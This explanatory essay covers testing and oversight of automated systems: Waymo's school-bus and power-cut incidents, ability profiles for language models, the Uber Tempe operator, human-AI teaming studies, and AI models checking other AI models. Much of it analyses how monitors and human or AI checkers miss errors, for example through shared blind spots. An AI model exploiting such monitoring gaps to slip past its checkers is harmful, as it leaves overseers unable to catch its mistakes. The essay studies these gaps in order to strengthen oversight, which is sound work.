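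The trial should last a set number of encounters rather than a set number of weeks. A three-week trial in July, when most schools are closed, would reveal little about how the cars handle school buses. Rarer faults also take longer to appear. If the update caused violations at 1 in 1,000 buses, the same small group of cars would need about 30 weeks to have the same chance of revealing the fault.

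Incident reports cover the whole fleet and can reveal faults that every earlier test missed, but only if someone notices the incident and the rules require a report. Shladover would add every human takeover to the events companies must report. A GlobalAutoRegs entry from May 2026 describes UN guidance that sets thresholds for reporting "critical occurrences". A threshold that covered only collisions and sudden manoeuvres would miss a robotaxi that smoothly passes a stopped school bus.

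### Testing a fix

NHTSA is investigating Waymo's school-bus remedy and will also look for the causes of the violations that continued after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

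That is encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many stopped buses its cars met where a camera or police officer would have caught a violation. If there were 10,000, a clean record would put the true violation rate below about 3 in 10,000. If there were only 100, the rate could still be 3 percent. Schools were also closed for part of that period.

Engineers can check whether a fix works beyond the reported cases by collecting many variations of the situation, using some to develop the fix and keeping the rest for a final test. If the car handles the first group but fails on the second, the fix was too narrow. Engineers also have to rerun their tests for older faults, in case the new software has brought one back.

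The hard part is deciding which situations belong together. Waymo's faults with school buses and police hand signals, for example, may have had different causes, but both involved situations where a car had to wait until a person let it proceed. A car must do the same for a crossing guard or a worker holding a stop sign. If Waymo had tested its school-bus fix on this whole class of situations, it might have found the hand-signal fault earlier.

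Fixing errors one at a time is especially slow when there are many rare ones. Suppose the software has 200 faults, each of which causes one failure per 100 million miles. Together they cause a failure every 500,000 miles, and fixing one of them lowers the failure rate by only half a percent. But if 50 of them come from a single weakness, correcting it lowers the rate by a quarter.

### Measuring the abilities of language models

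Testing situation by situation is even less practical for a language model, because nobody can list all the tasks people will give it. Some researchers therefore try to measure a model's underlying abilities and use them to predict how it will do on new tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* compares this to judging a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that they will probably fail at three. Knowing that they cleared 85 percent of past jumps is less useful, because that figure depends on how high the bar was.

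*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a method called ADeLe, which works in three steps:

1. Researchers wrote scoring guides for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, giving each demand a level from 0 to 5.
2. Fifteen language models answered the questions. For each demand, the researchers worked out how often a model succeeded at each level, using only questions where no other demand was higher.
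3. They fitted an S-shaped curve to those success rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

In its simplest form, the curve for a model of ability *a* facing a demand of level *d* is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*))),

where *k* sets how steep it is. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. With an invented steepness of 1.5, it would answer 88 percent of level-3 questions correctly but only 26 percent of level-5 ones.

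The model answered 62 percent of the natural-science questions correctly. If the researchers had added many copies of the hardest questions, that figure would have dropped below 40 percent, but the measured ability would still have been 4.3. Ability scores therefore avoid one problem with crash rates, which change with the mix of roads even when the driver stays the same.

### How well do the profiles predict failure?

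To test how well the profiles predict success, the researchers trained a separate program for each model that uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. The table uses the same kind of score as the pneumonia study, here the chance that the program ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Predicting from the model's average accuracy would score no better than guessing, because the average is the same for every question.

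| Questions used for the test | GPT-4o | OpenAI's o1 | Weighted average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The ratings clearly help, even on new benchmarks. The average score there was also higher than the 0.69 scored by a language model trained to make the same predictions directly from the question text.

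The predictions still miss many failures. The o1 model got about 157 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Suppose a user checks the answers with the lowest predicted chance of success, and checks enough of them to include a fifth of the correct answers. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the user catches about 116 of the 157 errors with a score of 0.85, and about 75, less than half, with a score of 0.71.

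Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88 percent accurate for models such as GPT-4o, even on unfamiliar tasks. The earlier paper reports a ranking score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. If the 88 percent is that score, it doesn't measure how often the predictions were correct, and it doesn't apply to unfamiliar tasks.

The drop on new benchmarks was largest for models that reason step by step before answering, such as o1. This is a concern because today's leading models work that way. The researchers attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that their benchmarks cover. They expect a wider range of questions to restore most of the lost accuracy, but they have not yet shown that it does. The method also covers only text, so it can't yet produce a profile for a robotaxi.

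In the workplace study, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues extended this approach to jobs. They estimated profiles for six AI systems from 19,535 rated questions. They also asked 410 employees to choose the five most important activities in their work and to divide 100 points among the abilities each activity needs. They calculated each system's suitability for an activity by averaging its abilities, weighted by those points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, from problem solving to building rapport.

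These scores rank systems but do not give any system's chance of success. The employees rated how important an ability was, not how much of it the work required. The study also did not compare the scores with how well the systems did the work. In a simulation, the method recovered the strengths and weaknesses of 20 artificial agents well, but the researchers had generated the agents' answers using the method's own assumptions.

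A weighted average can also hide a weakness that would make a system fail. On the study's logarithmic scale, the six systems averaged 5.6 for factual memory, 4.0 for language and 0.3 for object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects. They would average 5.1 on an activity that depended 90 percent on memory and 10 percent on object permanence, which is higher than their score on one that depended only on language. Yet if the activity can't be done without object permanence, they will probably fail at it. The researchers can adjust the formula to give more weight to the weakest ability. They found that moderate adjustments had little effect on which system came first, but a user also needs to know whether that system is good enough for the work.

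### Tests designed around human difficulty

A more basic objection is that people write the questions and the scoring guides, so both reflect what people find hard. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings describe what a task demands of a human. A programmer may have to plan carefully to write code that an AI system produces by matching patterns. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the team behind the earlier method chose the abilities in advance, assuming that humans, animals and machines may share them.

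Questions that are harder for people are not always harder for language models. In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic, the models' median accuracy was 58 percent on questions that people had labelled easy, 50 percent on medium ones and 54 percent on hard ones. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared language models with five French speakers on trivia questions. On the topics hardest for the models, the people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' scores stayed near chance at every level.

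*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles and reported that they missed "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 92 percent of the time, although over 80 percent of people found these words. All three words repeat a letter. The repetition may not be the cause, but a tester working from a list of human abilities would be unlikely to check whether repeated letters cause failures.

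Using a language model to rate the questions doesn't solve this problem. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models are poor at estimating how hard questions are for people, and that their estimates agree more with one another than with students' actual results. GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with how hard the questions were for students. Detailed scoring guides seem to help a great deal, since GPT-4o's ratings in ADeLe had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on. But even a perfect match with people's ratings would not show that the rated demands make a question hard for a model.

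How hard people find a task is still a useful guide to how hard a model will find it. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of 200 Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B solved 47 percent of the puzzles that people got right in all three attempts and 18 percent of those that people got wrong in all three. But the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5 percent of the puzzles that people got wrong in all three attempts. ADeLe's results on new tasks also show that demands defined by people can predict a good part of a model's success.

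The bias matters most for questions that seem too easy to ask. Exam writers leave out questions that everyone can answer, because they don't separate good students from weak ones, and many AI benchmarks are built from exams. Developers could correct for this by drawing test items at random from the work people give a model, and grading the trivial parts as carefully as the difficult ones. The rule of three would then apply to each kind of work separately. If a model sorted 300 lists of names without a mistake, it could still get as many as 1 list in 100 wrong over the long run, and the result would be poor evidence about whether it can sort dates.

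## Can human overseers catch errors they do not expect?

Tests don't find every fault, so companies often have a person watch an AI system, or answer its questions, and correct its mistakes. How much this helps depends on how many of those mistakes the person misses. Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 cases and a checker misses 1 in 20 of its errors. The share of cases that still go wrong is

1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000.

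A checker who misses half of the machine's errors leaves 1 in 2,000.

A checker who catches most familiar errors may still miss a larger share of a particular machine's errors. Suppose 10% of the machine's errors are unfamiliar, and the checker misses 50% of those but only 5% of the rest. Unfamiliar errors then make up more than half of the errors the checker misses.

But a strange error can also be easy to spot, because a person would not have made it. Anyone watching a car drive between cones into a closed lane can see that something is wrong. A human and a machine that make different errors could therefore work well together, if the human is watching and knows when to step in.

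### The operator in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had an operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB analysed video from inside the car and found that, during the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

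An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash, but with little time to spare. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian in plain view, and needed 2.1 seconds of hard braking to stop. That left the operator less than two seconds to decide that the car would not brake by itself. Uber's operators often met jaywalkers, so even an attentive operator might have spent that time waiting for the car to react.

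The operator did respond when the software alerted her to a problem. About 19 minutes before the crash, it signaled that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the emergency, the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, so she had to notice the danger herself.

The NTSB calls the operator's inattention a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means monitoring a system less carefully because it seldom fails. Research in aviation and other fields has found that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare. The operator had completed this 11.2-mile route 73 times with the software driving, or about 820 miles. If the software made a dangerous error once every 5,000 miles on average, she would have had an 85 percent chance of seeing none in that distance.

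A checker's complacency can cancel the benefit of a better machine. Suppose engineers reduce a machine's error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the checker becomes less watchful and misses half of the errors instead of 1 in 20. The share of cases with an uncaught error is still 1 in 20,000.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's supervision. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Since it usually checked only after someone reported a problem, the true number may have been much higher.

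After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that detects when the operator in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, then sends an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor. These changes should help with distraction, but they help less when an operator is watching the road and doesn't realise that the software has misjudged something on it.

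### One question about a school bus

Waymo says its remote staff answer questions from its cars but do not monitor the cars continuously, so they don't have to stay alert for a rare failure. But this also means they may know little about a situation beyond the car's question.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed.

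The car was acting correctly until a person intervened. Human checkers can introduce errors as well as fix them, and they have far more chances to introduce them when the machine is usually right. If a machine is right in 999 of 1,000 cases and its checker wrongly overrules 1 in 500 of those correct decisions, the checker introduces about two errors for every one the machine made.

The NTSB has not disclosed why the agent answered "No" or what the agent could see. The question's wording may have contributed, because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, and a "No" could apply to either. It also left out that students were boarding. The four vehicles that had already passed the bus could have given the impression that its signals were off.

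Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation seems likely, because the Waymo agents who lack US licences work overseas, and a delay of about 150 milliseconds makes little difference when the bus is stopped.

The senator's office also asked why the car followed unsafe advice, since Waymo says its software can reject suggestions. The answer is less clear, but a car usually requests help because its software is uncertain, so the software may seldom have enough confidence to reject the reply. Waymo's recall remedy was meant to keep cars stopped for a bus with its signals on, but it would not help if the software accepted an agent's incorrect report that the signals were off.

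The car could instead treat the reply as one more piece of evidence. Suppose its own software puts the chance that the signals are on at 90 percent, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1 time in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08,

or about 1 in 12. Waiting a little longer costs very little, so a risk of that size would be a good reason to stay put or ask a second agent.

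People are also not ideal at catching this error, because they make it themselves. Austin's school district has reported thousands of illegal passes in a school year, mostly by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Despite that title, NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

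A remote agent also can't correct an error if the car doesn't request help. A car that misidentifies a closed lane as open, for example, may not send a request. If a car requests help in situations that account for 40 percent of its errors, even a perfect agent will leave the other 60 percent uncorrected.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that this is the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars performed well at first and that the requests built up in the evening.

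*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Other accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some cars may have stopped more than once. The city's transport authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

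Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty for its 3,000 cars. Suppose each car needs 30 seconds of help every 50 minutes, a rate invented for illustration. On average, 30 cars will need help at once, and if they need it independently, the number will almost never exceed 70. But the same team could be overwhelmed if a shared problem made many cars need help at the same time.

Now suppose a power cut makes 1,000 of the cars request help after every five minutes of driving. Even if all 70 staff work only on those cars, they can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every seven minutes. Each car therefore drives for five minutes and then waits for about two, so about 300 cars are stopped at any moment, many of them at intersections.

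Human drivers also had trouble at the unlit signals, but the driverless cars all had to wait for the same 70 people. Identical software responded to the same situation in the same way, as it had when two Waymos hit the same towed pickup. This time, though, the cars weren't mistaken about what was in front of them. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

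The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross unlit intersections "more decisively". It also told the city that it had improved its staffing for emergencies, but did not give numbers. If the cars request confirmation less often, they will be less likely to block streets, but people will check fewer of their decisions. Waymo says the 7,000 crossings caused no incidents. By the rule of three, the true rate of incidents could still be as high as 1 in 2,300. Staff had also confirmed some of those crossings, so the record is weaker evidence about cars that cross without confirmation.

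### Do people and AI do better together?

In most other work, a person has more time to consider a machine's answer than the operator in Tempe did. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

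The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). If the results follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen result from a person working with AI will beat one from the better of the two alone about 44 percent of the time.

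When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). But when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One of the reviewed studies shows how this can happen. It used the same design for different tasks, with an AI system that was right 73 percent of the time. For the last column of the table, I calculated how often at least one partner would be right if their errors were unrelated.

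| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |

In both tasks, a person who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would have done much better than a person or the AI working alone. With the birds, people came close to that limit. With the hotel reviews, they did worse than if they had accepted every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. When a person and an AI make different errors, they can do better together, but only if the person has some skill at the task.

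This is a problem for anyone supervising a machine that outperforms them on average. A robotaxi crashes less often than human drivers do, so a person who could overrule it at any time might well make it less safe. The same person could still be better than the car at recognising a closed lane. The results suggest giving people particular situations to handle instead of letting them overrule the machine whenever they choose.

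There was little direct evidence for that approach in 2024. Only three of the experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the uncertainty range ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report newer evidence from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Studies that divided the work between people and AI tended to find better results on both comparisons. The researchers warn that this finding is exploratory, because those studies may have differed in other ways.

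The comparison with the better partner is demanding, since people may not know in advance which partner that will be. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, also points out that the 2024 analysis showed no clear overall loss or gain when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But the 2026 results, from an almost entirely different set of studies, make it unlikely that newer AI has removed the problem.

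These experiments probably overstate how well people catch rare errors. People soon learn to watch for mistakes when an AI system is wrong in 27 percent of cases, but if it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, they may never see a mistake during an experiment. *Confirmation bias* also describes an earlier study in which people and an AI system worked together on examples unlike those in the system's training data. We would most hope for human help with such examples, but on three difficult tasks the pairs did no better than the AI alone.

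### AI checking AI

Developers also use one language model to check another, partly because human checking is slow and expensive. A model doesn't get bored or distracted, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. If there are three wrong answers and each model picks one at random, they would agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors are correlated, substantially more so for more accurate models and for models that share a developer or a base architecture. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because certain wrong answers are nearly right and better models are more likely to choose them.

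This kind of agreement matters for checking because a model that would have given the same wrong answer will probably mark it as correct. Suppose a checker would fail half of the questions that the first model got wrong, and would give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. It would then approve about 30 percent of the first model's errors, compared with about 17 percent if it picked its wrong answers at random.

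Adding checkers doesn't solve the problem if they share a blind spot. The table is for a hypothetical machine that errs once in 1,000 cases, where an error gets through only if every checker misses it. In the middle column, each checker independently misses 1 in 20 errors. In the last column, all of them also miss the same tenth of the errors.

| Number of checkers | Cases that go wrong, independent checkers | Cases that go wrong, shared blind spot |
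|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 2 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 10,000 |

If the checkers share a blind spot, at least 1 case in 10,000 would still go wrong, even with a hundred checkers. A company that measured three such checkers separately would find that each missed 14.5 percent of errors. If it multiplied those rates, it would expect only about 1 case in 330,000 to go wrong and would think its system was about 33 times as reliable as it was. To avoid this mistake, it would have to measure how often all the checkers miss the same error.

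The correlation results suggest choosing a checker from a different developer, even if it is slightly less accurate. Suppose one checker misses 5 percent of errors when tested on a mixture of models' work, but 40 percent of those made by its own developer's model. A checker from another company that misses 10 percent of that model's errors would be better for checking that model's work. But models from different developers may still make similar errors. *AutoAnalysis* acknowledges this limit in its own method, which used AI agents to select the studies and extract the numbers, then an agent from another family of models to audit a sample.

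They also checked 30 papers themselves at each step. Even if they found no mistakes in those papers, the true error rate at that step could be as high as 10 percent. Human checks like these are most useful for estimating how often the AI checker is wrong. The Center for AI Safety needed human grades of the same work to learn that its AI judge was too generous to a newer agent.

A checker that works in a completely different way from a language model, such as ordinary chess software or a program that checks proofs in Lean, is less likely to share the model's blind spots. Few tasks have rules as exact as those of chess or Lean, but many have parts that do. For example, software can check that the figures in a report add up, even if it can't check the report's conclusions.

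Companies can also test checkers, whether people or models, by secretly adding known errors to the work they check. If a checker catches all of 60 planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 1 in 20. Planted errors may also help people stay alert, because they encounter errors more often. In Tempe, this test would have required a simulator, since nobody should plant a dangerous error in a car on a public road.

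The main weakness of this method is that someone has to think of the errors first. A company could reduce this problem by planting errors that have surprised people elsewhere, such as a web page full of impossible chess puzzles. It could also ask people who haven't worked on the system to invent others. A high score would still show only that the checker catches errors that somebody had imagined or seen.
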